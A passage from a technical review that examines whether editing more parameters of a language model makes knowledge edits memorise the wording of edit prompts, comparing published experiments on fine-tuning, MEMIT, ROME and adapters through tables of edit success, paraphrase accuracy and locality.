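| GPT-2 XL | 19.50 / 22.79 | 99.90 / 85.94 | 98.93 / 45.64 |
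| GPT-J | 13.29 / 15.47 | 100.00 / 97.73 | 99.81 / 45.44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.09 / 15.08 | 99.61 / 92.48 | 92.73 / 21.53 |

On GPT-J, FT-L scores 0.19 points lower than FT on edit success but 52 points lower on paraphrase accuracy. On Llama-2-7B, FT-L succeeds on more than nine in ten edit prompts but scores only about six points higher than the unedited model on rephrasings, so it is almost entirely memorising the wording of the edit prompts.

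Zhang and colleagues reused Meng and colleagues' settings for the two GPT models, so FT and FT-L again train one MLP matrix each, and the number of parameters can't explain the gap. The difference in layers may explain part of it on GPT-J. On GPT-2 XL, the two layers are adjacent (1 and 0) and the gap is still 40 points, most of which probably comes from the cap. Zhang and colleagues took the Llama-2-7B settings from Yao and colleagues and don't list the layers, so that row is weaker evidence about the cap than it looks.

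Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the layer fixed and rerunning FT-L with a series of looser caps. Edit success and paraphrase accuracy both rose. Some of the rise on rephrasings reflects more edits succeeding, since a very tight cap can make an edit fail even on the edit prompt. But with its usual cap, FT-L already succeeds on about 99 percent of edit prompts in the GPT models. Loosening the cap further can add almost nothing to edit success, so any further gain on rephrasings is a gain in generalisation.

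The overlap calculation predicts this pattern for a stronger edit. It also predicts that the new answer will spread to questions whose answers should not change. Zhang and colleagues found that this side effect was already pronounced by the time paraphrase accuracy became satisfactory.

The sweep is also evidence against the usual reasoning for the claim about parameters, which is that more freedom for gradient descent leads to more overfitting. A looser cap gives gradient descent more freedom too, since it allows every model the tighter cap allows and many others, but paraphrase accuracy went up.

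### The same pattern in a masked diffusion model

High edit success with low paraphrase accuracy also occurs in a masked diffusion model, which doesn't write from left to right. This kind of model starts with an answer made up entirely of blanks, predicts every blank from the words on both sides, and fills the blanks in over several rounds. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) fine-tuned one such model, LLaDA, with a constraint on the update and reported the best of the several constraint strengths they tried.

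After fine-tuning on 500 CounterFact edits, LLaDA generated the new answer for 99 percent of edit prompts but 28 percent of rephrasings. With a version of MEMIT that Park and Jo adapted to the model, it did so for 91 percent of edit prompts and 56 percent of rephrasings. They conclude that fine-tuning overfits to the wording of the edit, since the model clearly learned the edit itself.

Their results on KAMEL, a dataset with longer answers, show the same pattern. On 200 facts with two-token answers, fine-tuning and MEMIT both scored 60 percent on edit prompts, but fine-tuning scored 21 percent on rephrasings and MEMIT scored 36 percent. Edit success was equal, so more failed edits can't explain fine-tuning's lower score on rephrasings.

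The constraint protected the rest of the model: LLaDA's average on six general tests was 76.3 before the CounterFact edits and 76.2 after. But Park and Jo give a paraphrase score for only one strength of the constraint, and MEMIT changes different weights by a different procedure. So their comparison shows that a constrained edit can memorise wording even at its best setting, but not that the constraint causes this.

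### Smaller steps on a long series of edits

Sequential editing adds a complication, because each update also moves the model on facts it learned earlier. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on zsRE edits one at a time and changed only the MLP in its fifth layer. In one set of runs they varied the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Edit success | Paraphrase accuracy | Locality |
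|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 75.74 | 73.28 | 27.84 |
| 0.0001 | 67.68 | 61.75 | 41.55 |
| 0.00005 | 63.12 | 54.90 | 44.11 |

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered edit success by 12.6 points and paraphrase accuracy by 18.4, so the gap between them widened from 2.5 points to 8.2. Fewer edits succeeded, and a larger share of the successful edits worked only with the original wording. This agrees with the cap sweep, though the comparison is less clear because edit success also changed.

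But locality improved by 16 points. The model also got better at questions that require reasoning from the new fact, scoring 39.86 percent at the highest rate, 48.33 at the middle one and 45.97 at the lowest. A rate that is too low for rephrasings can therefore still be better for other uses of the edit.

### Stopping sooner

Raising the loss threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 lets training move on to the next fact once a one-token answer has a probability of about 90 percent, where it would otherwise need 99. Fu and colleagues tried five thresholds:

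| Loss at which training on a fact stops | Edit success | Paraphrase accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.74 | 73.28 | 2.46 |
| 0.02 | 78.06 | 74.87 | 3.19 |
| 0.05 | 79.61 | 76.22 | 3.39 |
| 0.1 | 80.07 | 76.76 | 3.31 |
| 0.2 | 78.87 | 75.04 | 3.83 |

Tightening the early-stopping threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered edit success by 4.3 points and paraphrase accuracy by 3.5. Fu and colleagues say that stopping early improves generalisation by preventing overfitting. But if training past 90 percent confidence had made the model memorise wording, edit success should have held steady or risen while paraphrase accuracy fell. A more likely explanation is that the extra steps on each fact disturbed facts the model had learned earlier.

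The paper also reports a run without a threshold, which scored 68.90 on edit prompts and 65.76 on rephrasings. This result fits the same explanation, but it is weak evidence because two of the run's other scores are identical to those of a separate fine-tuning experiment in the paper.

How training divides its steps made a much larger difference. Fu and colleagues allowed at most 30 steps per fact in total, but split them into anything from a single visit of 30 consecutive steps to 30 visits of one step each:

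| Visits to each fact | Most steps per visit | Edit success | Paraphrase accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 75.74 | 73.28 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 15 | 93.89 | 89.94 | 3.95 |
| 5 | 6 | 99.42 | 93.56 | 5.86 |
| 10 | 3 | 99.82 | 93.56 | 6.26 |
| 30 | 1 | 99.84 | 93.30 | 6.54 |

(The paper also has a row for three visits of ten steps, but its scores are exactly those given elsewhere for a different model.)

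Increasing the number of visits from one to 30 raised edit success by 24 points and paraphrase accuracy by 20. The gain in paraphrase accuracy doesn't show better generalisation, because the model kept more of its edits but carried a slightly smaller share of them over to rephrasings. Paraphrase accuracy stopped improving after five visits.

Raising the limit on a single visit from 30 steps to 60 or 90 changed none of the scores, apparently because training on each fact reached the loss threshold of 0.01 and ended before the 30th step. When an experiment also has a loss threshold, its step limit is a poor measure of how long training lasted.

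Fu and colleagues also removed the early-stopping threshold from their full method, which returns to each fact several times. Paraphrase accuracy barely changed, from 93.70 to 93.95 percent, but the model's score on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, fell from 58.84 to 53.11, and locality fell from 33.96 to 31.51. In this setting, early stopping preserved more of the model's other behavior but didn't improve accuracy on rephrased inputs.

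### Shrinking a finished update

Caps and learning rates change both the path that training takes and how far the weights move. Fu and colleagues also change the distance alone, by averaging the edited weights with the original ones after training. This reduces every weight's change by the same proportion, so the update keeps its direction.

With this averaging alone, edit success fell 2.5 points, from 99.43 to 96.97 percent, and paraphrase accuracy fell 1.6 points, from 93.70 to 92.07. The CoQA score recovered from 58.84 to 74.65, slightly above the original model's 72.60. Rephrasings lost less accuracy than edit prompts, although the overlap calculation implies they should lose more, because the new answer should have a smaller lead there. The differences are small, but they suggest that these updates were larger than necessary, as much for rephrasings as for edit prompts.

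### One fact at a time, or all of them in turn

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of training order on more models. Most fine-tuning baselines in model editing are "depth-first", meaning they train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move on to the next without going back. Ordinary fine-tuning is "breadth-first" and cycles through the whole dataset several times. Yang and colleagues switched from depth-first to breadth-first training and kept everything else the same, including updating the model on one example at a time. The table shows edit success and then paraphrase accuracy for FT-M and for AdaLoRA's low-rank adapters.

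| Dataset and model | FT-M, depth-first | FT-M, breadth-first | AdaLoRA, depth-first | AdaLoRA, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, Llama-3-8B | 75.3 / 67.2 | 99.7 / 91.8 | 3.8 / 3.3 | 90.5 / 69.7 |
| zsRE, Mistral-7B | 41.1 / 24.6 | 100.0 / 83.5 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 88.5 / 74.7 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 / 34.6 | 99.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 54.0 |
| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B | 80.0 / 52.6 | 99.9 / 75.1 | 8.4 / 6.1 | 96.3 / 44.1 |
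| CounterFact, Mistral-7B | 59.7 / 25.6 | 99.9 / 59.1 | 5.1 / 3.9 | 95.5 / 44.7 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.7 / 25.6 | 99.9 / 35.4 | 8.9 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 19.1 |

Cycling raised paraphrase accuracy in every row, in one case by 72 points. For FT-M on zsRE, however, edit success rose by almost exactly as much, so the results depended on wording about as much as before. The gap between the two scores went from 8.1 points to 7.9 on Llama, stayed at 16.5 on Mistral, and went from 24.1 to 22.2 on Qwen.

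That problem was that later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues divided 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B into five groups of 200 and trained FT-M on them depth-first. After training, edit success was 96 percent for the last group and 51 percent for the first. An edit that the model has lost also fails on rephrased inputs, so a low paraphrase score after a long series of edits may have nothing to do with wording.

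On CounterFact, better retention exposed a gap between edit success and paraphrase accuracy that overwriting had partly hidden. With FT-M on Qwen, edit success rose by 32 points and paraphrase accuracy by 10, leaving them 64.5 points apart. CounterFact's rephrasings in this experiment put unrelated text before the original edit prompt, so the model often failed to give the new answer even though the question itself was unchanged. AdaLoRA shows the same change more starkly. Its gaps ranged from 14 to 78 points with breadth-first training, whereas with depth-first training it kept so few edits that its 0.5-point gap on Llama and zsRE was uninformative.

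### Batch size and training code

Updating the model on several facts at once averages their gradients. Yang and colleagues found that larger batches preserved far more of the model's general ability under FT-M. They also found that larger batches lowered paraphrase accuracy, slightly for FT-M and more for AdaLoRA. If the number of passes through the data stays the same, larger batches also mean fewer steps, which could make the total update smaller. A smaller update would fit the results for caps and learning rates, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure how far the weights moved.

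The choice of software can matter more than any of these factors. Yang and colleagues ran their final method, which trains a single location in the model, with both their own code and LlamaFactory, a widely used fine-tuning library. For Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact, paraphrase accuracy was 11.77 percent with their code and 41.80 percent with LlamaFactory, while edit success was 99.73 and 99.43 percent. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the LlamaFactory version scored lower on edit prompts and higher on rephrasings.

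This pattern is the best evidence in these experiments for the idea that fitting the edits more tightly makes the model memorise their wording, but it is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to low-level details, such as whether the loss averages over tokens or over examples. These details did not include the number of trainable weights. A comparison of parameter counts that used two codebases could therefore show a 30-point difference unrelated to the number of parameters.

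### A gradient search that doesn't touch the weights

Step size also matters in MEMIT, although its gradient descent changes an internal vector rather than the weights. MEMIT takes the vector that the model computes at the last token of the subject, in one of its middle layers, and searches for a replacement that makes the new answer likely when random text precedes the edit prompt. A formula then computes weight changes, spread over several layers, that will make the model produce something close to the replacement by itself. The number of weights that change depends on the choice of layers. Since a replacement further from the original vector requires larger weight changes, the search determines their size.

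Many methods of this kind have inherited MEMIT's learning rate of 0.5 and a limit on the vector's length. Ye and colleagues found that this rate leads to vectors far longer than those the model normally produces, and that the limit only partly corrects this. When they lowered the rate to 0.01 and raised the maximum number of steps from 25 to 100 so that the search would still converge, the resulting vectors had normal lengths.

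The search with more steps has a smaller maximum update, because under Adam each step changes an entry of the vector by roughly the learning rate at most. An entry can therefore change by about 12.5 over 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.5, but only by about 1 over 100 steps at 0.01.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the slower search did better than MEMIT-LTI on every score that Ye and colleagues compared: edit success and four tests of whether the new answer appears where it doesn't belong, which is the problem MEMIT-LTI is meant to solve. MEMIT-LTI's constraints push the edited model to recall the new fact the way an unedited model uses a fact stated in its prompt, but the method keeps the learning rate of 0.5. Ye and colleagues didn't try MEMIT-LTI at the lower rate, where its constraints may still be useful.

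They also give no paraphrase score for the slower search, which is a serious omission here. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the restraint in MEMIT-LTI lowered paraphrase accuracy from plain MEMIT's 95.23 percent to 91.03 percent on GPT-J, and from 96.80 percent to 91.71 percent on Llama-2-7B. A smaller change to the vector could lower it in a similar way.

Edits can fail when the vector moves too little. Zhang and colleagues found that MEMIT's usual limit on the vector made some edits to GPT-2 XL fail badly and lowered MEMIT's recall scores. After they raised the limit from 0.75 to 1.25, MEMIT scored 99.32 percent on edit prompts and 92.73 percent on rephrasings.

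More steps may also achieve little if the search optimizes for the wrong task. In the masked diffusion experiments, the adapted MEMIT searched for a vector that worked when the whole answer was blank. Park and Jo gave the search four times as many steps, but edit success on two-token answers rose only from 60 to 64 percent. When they used some of the same number of steps on half-filled answers, which occur as the model writes, edit success reached 87 percent. Paraphrase accuracy was 52 percent, compared with 36 percent for the original version.

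### When an update is too small or too long

An update causes wording memorisation when it is just large enough to change the answer to the edit prompt. The clearest case is FT-L on GPT-J, which succeeds on nearly every edit prompt but fails on more than half of the rephrasings. Smaller updates start to fail on the edit prompt as well. Larger updates produce the new answer for more rephrasings, and eventually also for questions where it is wrong.

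Training for too long on one fact mostly harms the model's other abilities and, in a long series of edits, overwrites earlier ones. Overwriting lowers both edit success and accuracy on rephrased inputs, so a paper that reports only accuracy on rephrasings can make lost edits look like memorised wording. A larger update may help with memorised wording, while lost edits call for training on the earlier facts again, or training for less time on each fact.

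All of these effects occurred with the same number of trainable weights, and several exceeded 20 points. To attribute a drop in paraphrase accuracy to the number of parameters, an experimenter would have to train the one-layer and all-layer edits to the same loss, with the same code and the facts in the same order, and measure how far the weights moved in each.

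## What happens when more parameters are changed

An early comparison of one-layer and all-layer edits gave evidence against the claim. In 2021, De Cao and colleagues edited two small language models, one fact at a time. One was a version of BERT that classifies statements as true or false, and each edit reversed its classification of one statement. The other was a version of BART that answers zsRE questions, and each edit replaced its answer with another to which the model already gave a high probability. They fine-tuned either all the layers or only the one that did best on validation data, which was the first layer in both models.

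| Task | Layers trained | Edit success | Paraphrase accuracy | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | first | 100.00 | 42.24 | 99.44 |
| Fact-checking | all | 100.00 | 95.58 | 86.95 |
| Question answering | first | 98.68 | 89.86 / 93.59 | 91.43 |
| Question answering | all | 100.00 | 97.77 / 98.84 | 67.55 |

(The question-answering rows give paraphrase accuracy on back-translated questions, then on questions written by people.)

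On fact-checking, editing one layer flipped the verdict on every edited claim but on fewer than half of the rephrasings, which means the model had memorised the wording. Allowing all the layers to change raised accuracy on rephrasings by 53 points and left edit success the same. On question answering, it raised both scores.

A badly damaged model can also score well on rephrasings, so locality matters too. One version of De Cao and colleagues' learned editor, limited only by how far the weights moved, scored 99.01 percent on rephrased claims but flipped more than half of the unrelated verdicts. The all-layer edit to BERT flipped 96 percent of the rephrased claims and 13 percent of the unrelated ones, so the edited model still distinguished between them. The BART result is less reassuring because the all-layer edit changed about a third of the unrelated answers.

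The result fits a common view among editing researchers. As Park and Jo summarise it, ordinary fine-tuning spreads an update over many parameters and may disturb unrelated knowledge, while constrained fine-tuning reduces the disturbance but often overfits to the exact wording. On this view, restricting the edit makes the model more likely to memorise the wording, which is the opposite of the claim about parameters.

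### More free weights made a bigger update

Some of the gain probably came from the size of the update. De Cao and colleagues used RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient much as Adam does. The first step therefore moves every free weight by about the same distance $\delta$, however little that weight matters. To a first approximation, the step raises the new answer's lead $m$ over the old one on the edit prompt by

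$$\Delta m \approx \delta\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta_i}\right|,$$

where $i$ runs over the free weights. No term in the sum is negative, so every extra layer makes the step stronger.

Training stopped at the end of the step that flipped the answer, so it could change the logits more than necessary. Suppose the old answer leads by 4 logits and editing each of BERT's 12 layers would shift the difference by 0.9 toward the new answer per step. A one-layer edit flips the answer on its fifth step, after a shift of 4.5 logits, while a 12-layer edit shifts it by 10.8 on its first step. By the overlap calculation, the one-layer edit then changes the answer on prompts whose similarity to the edit prompt is above 0.89, and the 12-layer edit on those above 0.37. The 12-layer edit would therefore affect far more rephrasings, and more unrelated questions, even if all 12 layers represented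 the wording in the same way.

These numbers are hypothetical, but they agree with what De Cao and colleagues observed. Fine-tuning changed all of BART's layers by similar amounts and usually needed only one step. In BERT, fine-tuning all layers shifted the scores of many unrelated claims, often far enough to flip the verdict.

Capping the change to each weight should reduce the overshoot, and De Cao and colleagues repeated both edits with the cap used by Zhu and colleagues. On fact-checking, the all-layer edit's paraphrase accuracy fell from 95.58 to 83.30 percent and its locality rose to 94.07 percent, as one would expect from a smaller update. The one-layer edit's results hardly changed. Its paraphrase accuracy was 40.30 percent, still 43 points below the all-layer edit's. On question answering, both capped edits succeeded only about 81 percent of the time. The all-layer edit scored 76.41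 percent on back-translated questions and the one-layer edit 72.63 percent, while on human-written questions the difference was about one point.

The cap doesn't make the two updates equal in size, because with the same limit on each weight, 12 equal layers can move about 3.5 times as far as one. The limits may also have differed, since De Cao and colleagues chose the cap from five values based on the sum of edit success and locality.

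The choice of layer may also explain the gap. In BART, the gradients were largest in the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer, and De Cao and colleagues offer this as the reason editing the first layer worked best. In BERT, the single-layer edit was best on edit success and locality, but editing a different layer might have generalized better to rephrasings. The experiment does not show whether 42 percent is typical of one-layer edits or particular to that layer.

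### Single matrices, whole layers and 160 locations

Yang and colleagues tested many more layers. They trained 1,000 zsRE edits into each of three models, using a separate run for each of five locations in every layer: the MLP's up-projection, its down-projection, the whole MLP, the whole attention part and the entire layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so that model alone took 160 runs.

Some of these locations contain others. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, the down-projection has about 59 million weights, the whole MLP 176 million (it has a third matrix besides the two projections) and the entire layer 218 million. Almost every location gave nearly perfect edit success, so changing more weights could improve it only slightly. Sometimes it reduced edit success, which occasionally dropped at particular layers when the larger modules were edited. Edit success was most stable for the down-projection.

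In all three models, training the entire layer or the whole MLP gave higher paraphrase accuracy than training either projection alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that broader updates may help the model generalise to rephrased prompts. But training a single projection better preserved general ability, which they measured with maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions and translation.

The position of the layer also mattered. Paraphrase accuracy was highest when Yang and colleagues trained an early layer, around the third to the eighth. It was lower for later layers, with a small rise around layers 20 to 25. All the layers of a model have the same number of weights, so the parameter count did not cause this variation.

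The comparison between modules has the same weakness as the comparison between BERT's layers. An optimiser such as Adam makes a longer update to a module with three times the weights, and Yang and colleagues didn't correct for that. They also tried training several layers at once and training the full model, but left out those runs because they performed poorly and disrupted the model's general ability.

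### Training every weight

Yang and colleagues did report full fine-tuning in a later experiment, and it did well on rephrasings. They used the LlamaFactory library to train 3,000 edits from each of three datasets into the same three models, once training only the weights at a single location and once training all the weights. The third dataset, WikiBigEdit, contains real facts from Wikipedia, and they removed any that at least one model could already produce. The single location was one down-projection in Llama and in Qwen, and one entire layer in Mistral. Full fine-tuning therefore trained more than 100 times as many weights in Llama and Qwen, and about 33 times as many in Mistral.

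The table lists each method's edit success, paraphrase accuracy and the edited model's average on five general tests, in that order. Before editing, that average was 57.26 for Llama, 44.82 for Mistral and 58.52 for Qwen.

| Dataset and model | One location | All weights | General tests, one location | General tests, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, Llama-3-8B | 95.07 / 79.10 | 98.47 / 87.57 | 56.03 | 40.44 |
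| zsRE, Mistral-7B | 95.00 / 71.43 | 96.43 / 87.40 | 41.38 | 16.07 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5-7B | 98.77 / 75.67 | 99.17 / 84.73 | 60.83 | 59.05 |
| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B | 99.07 / 71.53 | 99.63 / 95.07 | 56.58 | 31.53 |
| CounterFact, Mistral-7B | 98.77 / 58.60 | 99.53 / 95.67 | 41.70 | 15.64 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.43 / 41.80 | 99.70 / 76.23 | 59.27 | 53.53 |
| WikiBigEdit, Llama-3-8B | 97.43 / 88.20 | 99.43 / 96.57 | 55.51 | 46.69 |
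| WikiBigEdit, Mistral-7B | 95.20 / 84.23 | 98.73 / 95.33 | 42.13 | 18.23 |
| WikiBigEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 98.33 / 82.67 | 99.50 / 96.17 | 59.03 | 58.08 |

Full fine-tuning had higher edit success in all nine rows, by 0.3 to 3.5 points, so the first half of the claim holds. It also had higher paraphrase accuracy in all nine, by 8 to 37 points, which contradicts the second half. Yang and colleagues call the outcome severe overfitting, but they mean the loss of general ability. A model that had memorised the wording of its edits would not answer 95 percent of rephrased questions with the new answer.

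Damage could explain part of the gain in Mistral, which lost more than half of its general score. It is a poor explanation for Qwen's gain on zsRE, where full fine-tuning left the general score slightly above its starting point and still beat the single-location edit by 9 points on rephrasings. On WikiBigEdit, Qwen lost less than half a point of general ability and scored 13.5 points higher on rephrasings than with the single-location edit. However, the general tests would not detect a model that keeps its skill at maths and translation but wrongly gives the new answer to related questions.

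Yang and colleagues also chose the locations for the single-location edits mainly to protect general ability. For Llama this meant layer 22, although early layers did better on rephrasings, so a one-layer edit elsewhere might close some of the gap. The experiment also doesn't equalise the size of the updates.

It is unclear why full fine-tuning performed poorly in the location study but well here. The difference may come from the software, because switching to LlamaFactory alone raised the single-location method's paraphrase accuracy by up to 38 points.

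### More edits for the same weights, and larger models

Training more edits into the same weights can widen the gap between edit success and paraphrase accuracy. With 1,000 zsRE edits in one down-projection of Qwen2.5-7B, Yang and colleagues measured 99.20 percent edit success and 83.40 percent paraphrase accuracy. With 3,000 edits in the same matrix, the scores were 98.87 and 74.37 percent, so the gap grew from 15.8 points to 24.5. This suggests that the analogy with ordinary overfitting is incomplete, because it implies that more edits should reduce memorisation of their wording.

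This makes sense because each new edit adds another fact in a single wording and gives the model no new wordings of the earlier facts. The ratio of weights to training sentences is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit will depend on its wording.

A pattern closer to the claim appears when the model itself grows. Yang and colleagues trained the down-projection of the same-numbered layer in four sizes of Qwen2.5, again on 1,000 zsRE edits:

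| Model | Weights trained | Edit success | Paraphrase accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 million | 99.20 | 83.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71 million | 99.00 | 78.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 142 million | 99.30 | 70.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 242 million | 98.60 | 65.30 |

As more weights are changed, edit success stays level while paraphrase accuracy falls by 18 points. But the drop doesn't closely follow the number of weights, since accuracy fell 4.6 points from the first model to the second with only 4 percent more weights changed. The trained matrix also makes up a smaller share of the larger models, about 0.3 percent of the largest and 0.9 percent of the smallest. Yang and colleagues searched for the best location only in the smallest model, because a full search in the largest would have taken too many resources, so the layer used in the larger models may have been less suitable. When they instead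 chose the layer at the same relative depth, paraphrase accuracy was about 68 percent in both of the largest two models.

### The nearest support for the claim

Fu and colleagues report the result that seems closest to the claim. They edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with zsRE facts and compared their method, which trains only the MLP of the fifth layer, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and low-rank adapters. The last column shows the CoQA score, which was 72.60 before editing.

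| Training | Edit success | Paraphrase accuracy | Difference | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer's MLP | 99.82 | 93.29 | 6.53 | 63.57 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.39 | 85.13 | 14.26 | 1.39 |
| Low-rank adapters | 98.06 | 73.52 | 24.54 | 69.10 |

The paper doesn't state which layers ordinary fine-tuning changed or what criterion ended the training. The term usually implies changing every layer. If so, the edit that could change far more weights had almost the same edit success, with paraphrase accuracy 8 points lower. That would support the second half of the claim, but not the first.

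The one-layer method also trains on each fact for several steps in a row and stops early. Neither seems to help much with rephrasings, since paraphrase accuracy hardly changed when Fu and colleagues removed either one alone. They didn't remove both at once, but these results still make the number of layers a more plausible cause.

The CoQA scores suggest another cause for the failures on rephrased questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could barely answer questions about a passage it was given. It may have become worse at answering questions in general, while still being able to complete the exact prompts from its training. That is a different problem from learning the fact too narrowly, and a smaller learning rate might have prevented it.

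The adapter results also count against the claim. Adapters normally have far fewer trainable weights than a whole MLP, let alone a whole model, yet they had the lowest paraphrase accuracy and the widest gap. The number of trainable weights therefore doesn't explain the order of the three methods. Adapters also reduced CoQA performance the least, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation for their failures.

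Results on the other datasets in the paper give weaker support to the first half of the claim. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on 79.46 percent of edit prompts about recent facts, 66.06 percent of those from biographies and 50.67 percent of counterfactual ones. The one-layer method scored above 99 percent on all three. Fu and colleagues give no paraphrase scores for these datasets.

### Lost edits in the layer-count test

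Fu and colleagues also directly varied the number of layers changed, in runs that went through the facts one at a time without returning to any. The table includes their runs on other single layers, with layers numbered as in the paper.

| Layers trained | Edit success | Paraphrase accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.74 | 73.28 | 2.46 |
| 6 | 85.49 | 83.38 | 2.11 |
| 7 | 85.31 | 81.81 | 3.50 |
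| 13 | 74.58 | 68.61 | 5.97 |
| 20 | 70.03 | 62.37 | 7.66 |
| 27 | 56.97 | 52.44 | 4.53 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 66.96 | 62.95 | 4.01 |
| all | 12.93 | 12.62 | 0.31 |

When all the layers were free to change, edit success and paraphrase accuracy both collapsed. The model gave the new answer to 12.93 percent of the edit prompts and 12.62 percent of the rephrasings. Because these rates are nearly equal, the low paraphrase accuracy isn't evidence that the model memorised the wording of the edit prompts. Locality was 1.85 percent, which means that almost every unrelated answer had changed too.

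Overwriting explains this better. If all the runs used the learning rate of the layer-5 run, each edit updated every layer at a rate suited to a single layer, and the damage accumulated over the series. Fu and colleagues conclude that small, targeted changes work better than widespread ones. Their conclusion is fair for single-pass sequential editing at this learning rate, but it isn't evidence that the all-layer edits depended on their wording.

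Going from one layer to three slightly supports the claim, since the gap between the two scores widened from 2.46 to 4.01 points. But edit success fell by 9 points instead of rising, and editing layer 20 alone produced a gap of 7.66 points. Changing which single layer was edited therefore affected the gap more than editing three layers instead of one.

### Spreading a MEMIT edit over more layers

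MEMIT can spread the same edit over more or fewer layers. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of layers because MEMIT, which edits several, showed less Editing Overfit than the one-layer ROME on both GPT models. MEMIT computes its weight changes by formula, so this experiment doesn't directly test what gradient descent does with extra weights.

On GPT-J, MEMIT normally edits layers 3 to 8. Zhang and colleagues kept layer 8 as the top layer and removed layers from the bottom, so a three-layer edit changed layers 6, 7 and 8. As the number of layers grew, paraphrase accuracy declined slightly, but the correct answer more often scored higher than the new one on questions where the new one was wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that spreading the update across more layers generally reduces Editing Overfit.

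The slight decline agrees with the second half of the claim, but the experiment's design could also explain it. Zhang and colleagues set the limit on how far MEMIT's vector can move in inverse proportion to the number of layers edited, apparently to give every version the same total budget. MEMIT uses a single replacement vector however many layers it edits, so the search can move that vector twice as far in a three-layer edit as in a six-layer one. Wherever the limit takes effect, the target change is smaller when more layers are edited, which would by itself lower both paraphrase accuracy and Editing Overfit.

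In the comparison between ROME and MEMIT, the number of layers changed doesn't consistently predict scores on rephrasings or Editing Overfit. ROME scored higher than MEMIT on rephrasings in both GPT models, by 3.5 points on GPT-2 XL and 4 on GPT-J, but on Llama-2-7B MEMIT scored 96.80 percent and ROME 93.60. MEMIT also had more Editing Overfit on Llama-2-7B, giving the new answer an average probability of 30.47 percent on two-step questions, against 21.66 percent for ROME. In all three models, the method that scored higher on rephrasings also gave the new answer more probability on questions where that answer was wrong.

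### Adapters in one layer, and adapters of different ranks

A recent experiment with low-rank adapters supports the first half of the claim. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) taught Qwen3.5-9B-Base legal facts, such as how each jurisdiction answers a question of housing law. One version placed adapters throughout the network. Another trained an adapter on the MLP down-projection of a single layer and froze the rest, imitating FT-L without its cap.

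The researchers tuned the one-layer version on the housing-law facts, trying six layers with three learning rates. They chose layer 8 with a rate of 0.0005 and used that setting on three collections of facts. The one-layer version beat the untrained model but scored below the full-network adapters on all three. The full-network version used a learning rate 25 times smaller, so the two runs differed in more than the number of weights trained. The scores measure how highly the model ranks the facts it learned, which is closer to edit success than to paraphrase accuracy.

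The paper tests rephrasing only for full-network training. On 126 housing-law questions rewritten to share about a third of their content words with the originals, ordinary fine-tuning's score fell from 0.658 to 0.592, where guessing scores 0.5. The score may have fallen only because the rewritten questions are harder. Without the same test on the one-layer version, the results also don't show whether full-network or one-layer training depended more on the wording.

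Varying the rank of an adapter comes closer to isolating the number of parameters, because the layers, matrices and data can stay the same. In the same paper, increasing the rank improved performance on the housing-law questions up to a point, after which the results could level off or decline. The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting, but they don't break these results down by wording. Changing the rank can also change the size of the update, since adapters usually multiply $BA$ by a constant divided by the rank.

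Edits can fail when too few weights are free to change. In tests by Yang and colleagues, RoseLoRA, an adapter method that changes only a sparse set of weights, reached at most 4.1 percent edit success, even when training cycled through the edits several times. They attribute the low success rate to the method's tight restriction on trainable parameters. The models' general ability hardly changed. A model that hasn't learned an edit can't overfit to its wording, so this result is evidence only about edit success.

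### Where the claim held and where it failed

None of these experiments trained a narrow edit and a broad edit to the same loss and then measured how far the weights moved in each, so the last column of the table matters as much as the verdict. "More" means the version with more trainable weights or more layers.

| Comparison | Edit success with more | Paraphrase accuracy with more | Claim about rephrasings | What else differed |
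|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Cao and colleagues: one layer or all, single edits to BERT and BART | equal or slightly higher | higher | failed | size of the update |
| Yang and colleagues: one projection or a larger module, 1,000 edits | about equal, less stable | higher | failed | size of the update |
| Yang and colleagues: one location or all weights, 3,000 edits | slightly higher | higher in all nine cases | failed | size of the update, choice of location |
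| Fu and colleagues: one layer or ordinary fine-tuning, zsRE | about equal | lower | held, but not isolated | training procedure, severe general damage |
| Fu and colleagues: one, three or all layers, one visit per fact | much lower | much lower | not isolated | later edits overwrote earlier ones |
| Zhang and colleagues: MEMIT over more layers, GPT-J | no figures | slightly lower | held, but not isolated | limit on the replacement vector |
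| *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*: adapters in one layer or throughout | higher | no one-layer score | not tested | learning rate |

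## When the new answer appears where it does not belong

Paraphrase accuracy only covers questions for which the new answer is right. Suppose an edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia. A model that answered "Philadelphia" to every question about Hughes, or to every question about anyone's origin, would score 100 percent on the edit prompt and every rephrasing. To distinguish this model from one that has learned the fact, a tester has to ask questions about Hughes or about other people's origins that have a different correct answer.

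### The questions in EVOKE

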